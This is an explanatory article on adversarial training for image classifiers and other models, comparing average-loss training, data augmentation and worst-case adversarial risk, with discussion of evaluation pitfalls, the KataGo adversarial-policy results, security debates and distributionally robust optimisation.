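# Adversarial training, data augmentation, and robustness as a worst-case criterion for machine learning

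## Average loss, worst-case loss and data augmentation

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their inputs. Ordinary training adjusts the model to lower its average error on the training examples as given. For each example, adversarial training first searches for a slightly altered version that the current model gets badly wrong, then adjusts the model on that version.

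The method is a response to a weakness of image classifiers. A network that classifies photographs well will often fail on a photograph with a faint, carefully computed pattern of noise added, even when people cannot see the difference. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Robustness*, their 2018 tutorial at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Mądry and Kolter showed a picture that a network labelled "pig" with 91% confidence. With the noise added at a strength of 0.005, the network labelled it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

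Adversarial training also resembles data augmentation, an older and more routine practice in which engineers add flipped, cropped or rotated copies of images to the training set. Augmentation usually makes a model more accurate on ordinary inputs. Whether adversarial training should do the same depends on how similar the two methods are, which is easiest to judge from their formulas.

### Average loss

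A classifier takes an input $x$, such as an image, and predicts a label $y$ using adjustable numbers called parameters, $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how bad the prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

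Inputs and labels come from some probability distribution $D$. The expected loss over that distribution is the population risk:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Nobody knows $D$ in practice, so training uses the average over $n$ collected examples instead. Choosing the parameters that make this average smallest is empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

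The standard way to train a neural network is stochastic gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in parameter space that lowers their loss fastest, moves the parameters a little that way, and repeats. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the population risk is the error rate, and clean accuracy is one minus that rate.

A model can have a low average loss and still fail badly on rare inputs. Mądry and Kolter described adversarial noise as a "needle in a haystack": almost every correctly classified image may have a misclassified image very close to it, but these misclassified images barely affect the population risk as long as $D$ almost never produces them.

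### Data augmentation

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, set out what augmentation does to the objective. At every training step the program draws a random transformation $g$ for each example in the batch, say a small rotation, and computes the update on the transformed input $gx$ with the label unchanged. On average over the draws, this update equals the gradient of a different loss, one that averages over all the transformations. So the procedure amounts to solving

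$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}\big[L(\theta, g x_i, y_i)\big]$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of the transformations. Because the engineer fixes $Q$ without regard to the model's current mistakes, the name for this here is random augmentation.

*Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022), gives a helpful picture of the change.

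ERM treats the data as isolated points, and augmentation replaces each point with a cluster of nearby variants. Chen and colleagues prove that if the transformed data follow exactly the same distribution as the originals, averaging over each cluster reduces the variance of what the model learns. If the distributions match only approximately, the averaging also introduces a bias, and augmentation may not help. In their small trial on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, random flips and crops raised test accuracy, more so with half the training data.

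The bias from augmentation can be serious. In *The geometry of invariant learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) give the example of handwritten digits, where a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9 and makes the retained label false. Their bounds suggest that larger transformations do more to prevent overfitting but also distort the data more, so even ordinary augmentation improves accuracy only under some conditions.

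### The perturbation set and adversarial risk

A worst case needs a boundary, since with unlimited changes anyone could turn a picture of a pig into a picture of an airliner. The perturbation set $\Delta$ is the collection of changes $\delta$ that the designer allows and that should leave the correct label as it is. Most research defines it with a norm, a measure of the size of a change, and a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest size allowed:

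$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

Two norms are common measures of the change to an image. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of 8 on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale lets every pixel change by up to 8 levels at once. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that other researchers have used rotations, translations and smooth deformations, and that the right set of perturbations depends on the domain.

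Replacing each example's loss with the highest loss in its perturbation set gives the adversarial risk:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Papers use different names for the expected worst-case loss. Tsipras and colleagues call it "expected adversarial loss", *Ignition Phase* (2025) uses "adversarial generalization error", and *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) uses "population robust risk". The 2026 paper also counts changes to a language model's internal representation of text as possible perturbations.

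Adversarial risk mixes worst-case and average loss by taking the maximum within each example's neighbourhood and then the mean over examples. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) writes the standard, augmented and adversarial objectives in one notation, where all three have the same outer average and differ only in the operation inside it. A model can therefore have a low adversarial risk and still fail completely on some kinds of input, if those inputs are rare enough to barely move the mean. Online hard example mining instead takes the maximum across examples, training on the hardest unaltered example in a batch. *MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) points out that this reweights the data toward difficult cases, which differs from requiring stable predictions around each case.

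The adversarial risk is at least as large as the population risk if $\Delta$ includes "no change", and at least as large as the augmented risk if every random transformation stays within $\Delta$. A model with a very small adversarial risk therefore also has a small population risk. But adversarial training is not necessarily the best way to achieve a small population risk, because minimizing an upper bound on the population risk may not minimize the risk itself.

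### The adversarial training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) gave adversarial training its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They split the min-max problem into an inner search for a damaging change to the input and an outer search for good parameters. They traced this kind of problem back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on it from the 1930s.

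1. The program draws a batch of training examples and holds the model's parameters fixed.
2. For each example it starts from a random point inside the perturbation set.
3. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result lies outside the perturbation set, it projects the result back to the nearest allowed point. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget this just means clipping each pixel's change to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.
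5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 a set number of times, it puts the altered input in place of the original and makes an ordinary parameter update on it.

In symbols, each step of the inner search is

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

This is projected gradient ascent on the loss, but the literature almost always calls it projected gradient descent (PGD), because it is equivalent to descent on the negative loss. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. For CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of 2 with a budget of 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. Each round of training on CIFAR-10 therefore needs seven gradient computations for the search and one for the update, roughly eight times the computation of an ordinary round.

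The outer update in step 5 treats the altered input as fixed, even though it depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the point where the function reaches that maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because common neural networks are not smooth everywhere and the search finds only an approximate maximum. The case for the procedure is therefore partly empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

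Mądry and colleagues also checked whether the inner search was missing points with much higher loss. In the 2017 version of the paper, they restarted the search from 100,000 random positions around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conceded that isolated, much higher peaks might still exist.

Any such search gives only a lower limit on the true maximum loss. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the budget held fixed, its accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against 7 steps, and 45.8% against 20 steps. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the attack used to measure it is also reported.

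### One input with four variants

Suppose an input has four allowed variants, and the model's cross-entropy losses on them are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.3. The unaltered original is one of the three variants with a loss of 0.1. The model gives the correct label a probability of about 90% on those three and about 10% on the fourth.

ERM uses only the original, so the example contributes a loss of 0.1 and the model appears to have almost learned it. Random augmentation, with all four variants equally likely, has an average loss of $(0.1+0.1+0.1+2.3)/4 = 0.65$, and one draw in four selects the hard variant. Adversarial training, if its search succeeds, has a loss of 2.3 and bases its whole update on the hard variant. It is worst-case augmentation in the sense that it adds variants, as random augmentation does, but searches for those with the highest loss under the current model.

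If a second example has a loss of 0.1 on all four variants, the adversarial objective over the two examples is $(2.3+0.1)/2 = 1.2$. This criterion is mixed because it takes the maximum loss within each example's neighbourhood, then averages those maxima across examples.

The same update can also count as progress under one of the three methods but not under another. For example, an update might lower the loss on the hard variant from 2.3 to 0.5 and raise the loss on each of the other three, including the original, from 0.1 to 0.4. The worst loss falls, and so does the average, from 0.65 to 0.425, but the loss on the original quadruples. The definitions also allow an update that lowers all four losses.

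Random draws soon find the hard variant when there are only four, but they almost never do with real images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Zero-mean random noise raises the sum at some pixels and lowers it at others, so the effects mostly cancel. An adversary changes every pixel so that the sum moves in the same direction. For an MNIST image of 784 pixels with weights of equal size, the worst change moves the sum $\sqrt{784} = 28$ times as far as random noise of the same strength per pixel typically does.

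Gong and colleagues found a similar contrast for smooth losses. Averaging over small, zero-mean noise cancels its first-order effect on the loss, while taking the worst of several noisy copies keeps that effect as a penalty on how steeply the loss changes around the input. Their method, MaxUp, draws a few random copies of each image (four in their experiments on the ImageNet photograph collection) and trains on the one with the highest loss, so it falls between random and worst-case augmentation.

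Goodfellow and colleagues compared random noise with an early form of adversarial training on MNIST. Their method altered inputs with one gradient step and gave equal weight to clean and altered inputs. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with random noise of plus or minus $\varepsilon$ on each pixel only reduced the error to 86.2%, while adversarial training cut it to 17.9%. The last figure overstates the network's robustness, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

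### The question in 2018

By 2018 researchers had a clear objective and a workable way to train models on it, and some had begun to explore uses besides defence. In the abstract for their NeurIPS tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter promised to go beyond security and discuss robustness as a regulariser, a way to keep a model from overfitting. On one slide they compared the expected loss with the expected maximum loss and added that "this goes beyond deep learning". The comparison applies to any model with a loss function, including linear classifiers and decision trees.

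They then asked whether adversarial training is an "ultimate" version of data augmentation, since it trains on the "most confusing" version of the training set, and whether it always improves performance on ordinary inputs. Tsipras and colleagues, including Mądry, called this a popular view and explained the reasoning behind it. The perturbation set contains changes that a good model should ignore even without an attacker. Training on the worst of these changes augments the data in the most confusing, and therefore most helpful, way. If this reasoning is right, adversarial training should raise clean accuracy.

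The success of random augmentation is not evidence that the most confusing examples are the most helpful, because random augmentation does not select examples for how much they confuse the model. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that engineers usually augment data with changes they expect in the test set, such as translations, whereas adversarial inputs are unlikely to occur naturally. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes adversarial training from augmentation more firmly, arguing that ordinary augmentation uses no knowledge of the model and that adversarial training does not teach a model to ignore many large changes.

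Despite both differences, training on unnatural inputs could still help a model learn better rules for natural ones, and Goodfellow and colleagues did report a lower error on clean digits after adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the number of training examples.

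## Arguments for and against a worst-case learning objective

Higher clean accuracy is only one possible reason to train on worst-case loss, and much of the early research had other aims. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, lists three common ones: stopping attackers, finding out how badly a system can fail, and measuring progress towards human abilities. Each aim requires different evidence, since a model that withstands one kind of attack may still fail often when nobody is attacking it.

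### Attackers, accidents and human ability

Security is the most familiar reason for a worst-case objective. A spammer gains when a filter lets a message through, and a malware author gains when a detector labels a harmful program as safe. These people choose their inputs, so past data are a poor guide to how often bad inputs will arrive once someone can profit from them. Carlini and colleagues were cautious about the popular example of altered road signs, because few attackers would have a financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

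The reliability motive needs no attacker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion and a tester who tries a million random inputs. The probability that the tester sees at least one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0009995$$

or just under 0.1%. The tester will almost certainly record a perfect score, exactly as for a system that never fails. A 95% chance of seeing one failure would take about three billion tests. But a system that handles a billion inputs a day would fail about once a day.

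A search for failures may find one in a few steps. Carlini and colleagues regard a powerful search that finds nothing as strong evidence that the system will not fail by chance either. This evidence applies only to the kinds of changes searched, so a search over small pixel changes gives no information about fog or a tilted camera. Finding a failure also does not show that accidents are likely, since the input may almost never occur naturally. The reliability argument is therefore strongest when a single failure would be very serious, or when nobody knows what inputs the system will receive.

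Image classifiers match human accuracy on some tasks, yet small changes to the images can push their accuracy down to random guessing or far below it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people and machines make these decisions in fundamentally different ways, and that robustness measures a kind of progress that average accuracy misses. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* with a thought experiment in which a classifier labels a photograph of a cat as "dog" because there is a tennis ball in it. Tennis balls often appear with dogs in the training data, but no person would use one to tell a dog from a cat. Mangal and colleagues argue that every adversarial example exposes a similar mistake, because a pattern with no meaning for people changes the prediction.

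People are an imperfect standard, though. Carlini and colleagues note that people also seem to fall for some adversarial examples when they see an image only briefly.

### From the worst possible input to a nearby one

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned the reliability motive into a training objective. They start with systems in which even one catastrophic error is unacceptable. A low average loss guarantees nothing about any particular input, so the natural target is the worst-case risk, the highest loss on any example that the data distribution can produce:

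$$R_{\max}(\theta)=\sup_{(x,y)\,\in\,\mathrm{supp}(D)} L(\theta,x,y)$$

Here $\mathrm{supp}(D)$, the support of $D$, is the set of examples that can occur, and the supremum is in effect the maximum.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a realistic problem. The computation needed for an exhaustive search can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The search would also require knowing which inputs can occur and the correct label for each, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

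A local search avoids both difficulties. It starts from an example with a known label and looks for the highest loss within the budget $\varepsilon$, where the label stays the same. The adversarial risk is the average of these local maxima, none of which can exceed the global maximum. It is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case risk, so a small worst-case risk implies a small adversarial risk.

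The bound relies on Uesato and colleagues counting only points in the support of $D$ as neighbours. Practical attacks search over all pixel changes within the budget, including many that might never occur naturally. A model could classify every natural image correctly but fail on computed noise patterns that no camera could produce. Its worst-case error on natural images would be zero but its adversarial risk large, so the adversarial risk would not be a lower bound. If an attacker can upload any file, the noisy images are possible inputs and the bound holds. If the only concern is accidents, the bound requires that natural processes could produce the altered images, however rarely.

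### Why attack-based scores are too optimistic

Even the local maximum is usually too hard to compute exactly, and an attack gives only a lower bound on it. Uesato and colleagues point out that relying on this bound changes the kind of error in the result.

A held-out average is an unbiased estimate of the population risk. A particular test sample may be easier or harder than usual, but these errors cancel out over repeated samples, and a larger sample makes them smaller. An attack-based score has no such balance. If $\hat R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta,f)$ is the expected loss under attack $f$, then

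$$\hat R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta,f)\;\le\;R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)$$

When an attack misses an adversarial example that exists, the model looks more robust than it is. Testing ten times as many images with the same weak attack gives a more precise estimate of the model's error under that attack, not of its worst-case error. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between these two errors the model's "obscurity" to the attack.

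They showed that the gap could be very large. They used an attack that needs no gradient, because many defences had made the gradient useless to an attacker. The attack instead compares the model's outputs at randomly shifted inputs. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 75% to below 10%. On ImageNet with a budget of 2, the accuracy of a defence that tries to remove the noise before classification fell from 75% to zero. They found no such large drop for adversarial training, and could report only that its true accuracy was below the original 47%.

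The same problem can affect training. If the attack used in training is weak, an update can lower the measured loss by making harmful input changes harder to find instead of removing them.

A certifier is a program that searches for a proof that no change within the budget can alter a given prediction. A sound certifier never approves a vulnerable input, but it may fail to find a proof for a safe one. Mangal and colleagues therefore distinguish verified robust accuracy, which is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy on the test set, from accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. A certifier that could always determine whether an input is safe would give the exact figure, but this problem is NP-complete for neural networks, so the computation can become impractical for large ones.

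### Go programs with superhuman average strength

A separate worst-case objective would be unnecessary if better average performance also made systems robust. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on programs for the board game Go, whose training should have favoured robustness. These programs learn by playing against themselves, so they always face an opponent that is trying to win. Idealised versions of this process provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

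Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet human amateurs could beat this opponent, because it played Go badly and won only by leading KataGo into blunders. Human experts learned the same strategy and used it, without computer help, to beat several superhuman programs.

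Repairs had limited success. Wang and colleagues blocked their first exploit with a hand-written rule, then trained a new opponent against the repaired program. The new opponent found a different weakness and won all 1,048 games against the version that played without search. The core of this weakness persisted in versions of KataGo adversarially trained against the attack. A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), continued the discussion of the problem.

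KataGo's self-play results were an average over opponents that played much like KataGo, so a very different opponent could still beat it. This is good evidence that average performance can be strong while worst-case performance is poor, even at a very high level of skill. It is weaker evidence for training on small perturbations, because the opponent made ordinary legal moves and was not limited to small changes to an input, and because training against a known attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

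### The dispute over security

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) accepted that attackers are a real problem but doubted that defences against small perturbations do much to stop them. They found more than fifty papers that used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random example from the data and may change it only slightly, as measured by a norm.

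They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to work under these rules, and found no compelling case. Spammers can write a message from scratch. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that an ordinary input will be misclassified. Every model that makes errors is vulnerable to this, and many of the defences they reviewed raised the error rate. Such a defence makes the system easier to fool for an attacker who can choose among ordinary inputs. They concluded that researchers should treat a loss of clean accuracy as a loss of security unless they can justify the loss for a particular application.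 They suggested presenting small-perturbation work as "machine learning contributions and not security contributions", because errors found by optimisation are still worth removing if possible.

Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented in a separate passage of the same paper. He argued that an ordinary test set may not represent the conditions a system will face in use, particularly when attackers are present. An attacker cares less about how many misclassified inputs exist than about how easy they are to find and whether the same trick works repeatedly and on other models. His example was the one-step gradient attack, which picks a single point near each image. Together these points have zero volume in the space of images, yet they fool most undefended models very reliably. Goodfellow wanted researchers to weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy using their best estimate of actual conditions.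 He also defended research on small perturbations as basic research that might later help with security.

In 2023, Mangal and colleagues conceded that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and rarely use certified defences, but argued that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for security. A model that fails against an attacker limited to small changes will also fail against one who can make those changes and others. This is correct, but meeting the requirement does not protect a model from an attacker who is not limited to small changes, or from the test set attack.

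Their evidence about whole systems is more suggestive. In work on vehicles and machines that steer by camera, more accurate vision models can give stronger formal safety guarantees, and models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are robust. This correlation leaves open whether robust training makes the system safer overall.

Security concerns therefore justify small-perturbation training only if attackers can alter inputs only slightly, and attack often enough or do enough damage to make the extra errors on ordinary inputs worthwhile.

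### How common attacks must be

Goodfellow's proposal leads to a simple calculation. Suppose a share $p$ of all inputs come from an attacker who stays within the budget, the rest are ordinary, and every error costs the same. The accuracy of a model is then

$$(1-p)\times\text{clean accuracy}+p\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

For CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, report 95.2% clean and 0.8% robust accuracy after standard training, against 87.3% and 45.8% after adversarial training. The two models are equally accurate when the loss on ordinary inputs equals the gain on attacked ones:

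$$7.9\,(1-p)=45.0\,p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{7.9}{52.9}\approx 14.9\%$$

| Share of inputs attacked | Accuracy after standard training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 85.2% |
| 15% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 66.6% |
| 100% | 0.8% | 45.8% |

The adversarially trained model becomes the better choice only when attacks make up at least about 15% of inputs. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the standard model is more accurate by almost 8 percentage points.

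If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share of attacks falls to about 1.7%. At a hundred times the harm, it is below 0.2%. But the measured robust accuracy is probably too high, for the reason that Uesato and colleagues gave. If a stronger attack cut it from 45.8% to 30%, with everything else unchanged, the break-even share would rise to about 21% when attacks and ordinary errors do equal harm. If attackers ignore the budget and fool both models equally often, the adversarially trained model is not better at any share of attacks.

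Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a similar comparison of three models. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that also trains on adversarial examples, beat the undefended model when attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. A third model, trained with projected gradient descent, was never the best choice, even though it was more robust than the undefended model and had higher clean accuracy than the logit-pairing model.

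These calculations require a value for $p$, which is often unknown, and attackers may become more or less active when they see how well an attack works. Choosing between the models then requires a rule that does not depend on knowing the probabilities.

### Minimax decisions and distributional robustness

Wald, the statistician whom Mądry and colleagues credited with early work on such problems, developed a rule of this kind called the minimax rule. It selects the decision whose largest expected loss, over all the states of the world that might be true, is smallest. The rule requires a list of possible states but not their probabilities.

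Related ideas developed in operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), credits Soyster with proposing robust optimisation in 1973. The planner specifies a set of possible values for an unknown quantity, rather than a probability distribution, and picks the plan whose worst result across that set is best. Researchers long neglected the method, then revived and extended it from the late 1990s.

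Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) keeps probabilities but allows for uncertainty about them. Its standard early example is Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor, who must decide how many papers to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The vendor chooses the quantity with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution that has that mean and variance. In general form, DRO solves

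$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of distributions that the designer considers possible. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the observed data distribution, the problem reduces to ERM.

Worst-case objectives in machine learning long predate deep networks. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) notes earlier work on minimax risk for linear classifiers and support vector machines. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, group adversarial training with robust statistics and robust optimisation. They distinguish robustness from adaptivity, in which a system changes its behaviour as new information arrives. A fixed robust design is most useful when no such information is available. By the same reasoning, a spam filter that engineers can retrain every day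 needs a worst-case guarantee less than a device that nobody can update.

#### Adversarial risk as a worst distribution

The link between adversarial training and DRO is exact. Let $\mathcal{Q}_\varepsilon(D)$ be the set of all distributions that someone could make from $D$ by moving every input a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ and keeping its label. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]\;=\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_\varepsilon(D)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

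The left side is the adversarial risk and the right side is a DRO objective. The set $\mathcal{Q}_\varepsilon(D)$ is an ∞-Wasserstein ball. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) explains informally that two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other in the ∞-Wasserstein metric if moving each point by at most $\varepsilon$ can turn one into the other.

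The proof has two steps, which Kuhn and colleagues give under mild technical conditions and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives in a similar form:

1. Take any distribution in the set. Each of its points lies within $\varepsilon$ of an original point, so its loss is no higher than the maximum loss around that original. Averaging over all the points shows that the expected loss cannot exceed the adversarial risk.
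2. Now move every original point to the place within $\varepsilon$ where its loss is highest. The resulting distribution belongs to the set, and its expected loss equals the adversarial risk.

In the earlier example of two training inputs, replacing the first input with its hard variant, which has a loss of 2.3, and keeping the second, which has a loss of 0.1, gives a new dataset. Its average loss is 1.2, which equals the adversarial risk.

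By this equality, adversarial risk is the ordinary expected loss on the least favourable of a set of possible future datasets, so the objective makes sense even without an attacker. Mangal and colleagues prove a matching guarantee for accuracy. Suppose inputs with different correct labels are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, and moving an input by up to $\varepsilon$ never changes its correct label. Then a model's accuracy on any distribution in $\mathcal{Q}_\varepsilon(D)$ is at least its verified robust accuracy on $D$.

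The guarantee covers only shifts of this kind. Photographs from a new camera may differ from the old ones by much more than $\varepsilon$ at every pixel. The guarantee also doesn't cover a change in class proportions, because the shifts it covers leave every point's label and weight unchanged.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, treat robust classification as a game between an adversary who chooses the shifted data and an algorithm that chooses the classifier. They prove that the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. They also show that the adversarial risk corresponds to the unavoidable error in telling apart a particular pair of class distributions within the allowed set. In theory, then, robust classification is ordinary classification of the hardest data the adversary can produce.

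A different measure of distance gives a different objective. The 1-Wasserstein distance limits how far the data move on average, so a small share of the points may move very far. For a convex loss with a bounded slope and no limits on the input space, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst expected loss within a distance $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L\big]+r\cdot\mathrm{lip}(L)$$

where $\mathrm{lip}(L)$ is the steepest slope of the loss as the input changes. Here the worst-case objective is the average loss plus a penalty on sensitivity, which is a standard form of regularisation. This supports the suggestion in Mądry and Kolter's tutorial that robustness can act as a regulariser, although the formula does not cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex in the input.

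### Is the perturbation set arbitrary?

All these results take the perturbation set as given, and critics object that the usual choice has little to do with what people see or what attackers do. Shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change in most norms. Gilmer and colleagues argue that allowing larger perturbations does not help, because one image may look almost identical to the original while another at the same distance looks obviously altered.

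They also tested how well robustness carries over to other changes. They took the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which other researchers had failed to break within its stated budget, and altered only the background of each digit. The digits remained easy to read, but accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a line at a random angle across the image and typically found an error within about six attempts.

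Carlini and colleagues agree that norm limits match real threats poorly, but argue that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without some precise limit. They add that a model that fails under small norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats.

Mangal and colleagues also point out that nobody has a formal definition of when two images mean the same thing, which the alternatives would need. A second neural network could judge this, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a proof that relied on the second network would be worthless. They add that methods developed for norms can extend to other changes. A rotation is not a small pixel change, but a designer can limit its angle and search over angles instead.

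These replies justify using norms as a test bed, but they do not show that training on one perturbation set protects against another, and the background experiment is clear evidence that it may not. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally intended norm-limited examples as a toy problem whose solution might generalise. Gilmer and colleagues observed in 2018 that the best solutions optimised the chosen measure directly and seemed not to generalise. For a learning objective, the perturbation set is best understood as an assumption about which differences a model should ignore, like an engineer's decision to flip training images of photographs but not of digits.

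### Is the maximum too pessimistic?

Researchers criticised worst-case methods as too cautious long before adversarial training. Kuhn and colleagues explain that robust optimisation treats every value in its uncertainty set alike and optimises only for the worst, which can make its decisions too cautious to be useful. This concern led researchers to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Adversarial training is open to a similar criticism, because it may update the model on a variant of an input that would occur once in a billion times while the model still makes mistakes on common inputs.

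Part of the reply is that adversarial risk still averages over examples, which limits the influence of any single terrible input. In the DRO version, every point must also stay within $\varepsilon$ of its original position. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* shows that adversarial risk is therefore no larger than the worst-case risk under Wasserstein distances that limit only an average of the movement. The designer can reduce the pessimism further by lowering $\varepsilon$ (setting it to zero gives ERM) or by using a softer criterion that ignores a small share of the allowed changes.

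DRO's supporters also appeal to ambiguity aversion, the preference for known risks over unknown ones. In Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one with unknown proportions, and many choose the known urn even though the other could offer equal or better odds. Economists later developed maxmin expected utility, a theory of choice that allows for this preference. Kuhn and colleagues treat it as a philosophical basis for DRO. But a common human preference is weak evidence that a learning algorithm should share it, particularly when the designer has plenty of data on the expected inputs. The pessimism is easier to defend when the probabilities are unknown and failures are serious, as in the break-even calculation.

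### When reweighting leads back to ERM

A more technical objection is that distributional robustness may achieve nothing in classification. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied a popular form of DRO in which the adversary can only reweight examples, up to a limit on the total change, and cannot move them. They proved that this form of DRO favours the same classifiers as ERM, although they had expected it to produce classifiers that cope with shifted data.

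The reason is easiest to see with the error rate, where each example has a loss of 0 or 1. The adversary raises the weight of the misclassified examples as far as the limit allows. Since all errors have the same loss, the worst-case error depends only on the number of errors. Suppose the weights average 1 and their mean squared deviation from 1 can be at most 0.5. A classifier with 5% errors then has a worst-case error of about 20%, and one with 10% errors has a worst-case error of about 31%. As long as the worst-case error stays below 100%, a classifier with fewer ordinary errors also has a lower worst-case error, so minimising the ordinary error rate also minimises the worst-case error.

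Training normally uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead of the error rate, but this does not solve the method's problem. Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, the robust objective still has a solution that makes the best predictions for the original distribution. They also show that, for binary classification with limited data, its solutions match those of ERM with a steeper loss, which mainly makes the model more sensitive to outliers. In their experiments on MNIST, the reweighting method had an error rate of 11.5%, compared with 10.0% for ERM.

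The result does not carry over to adversarial training, which moves points instead of reweighting them. In the example with two inputs, both had a loss of 0.1 before any change. No choice of weights can raise their average above 0.1, but moving one of them raises it to 1.2. Moving points can also reverse which of two classifiers has the lower error. On CIFAR-10, the standard model in the break-even calculation makes fewer ordinary errors than the adversarially trained one but far more errors under attack. Hu and colleagues note that DRO with Wasserstein distances can make classifiers robust to adversarial examples.

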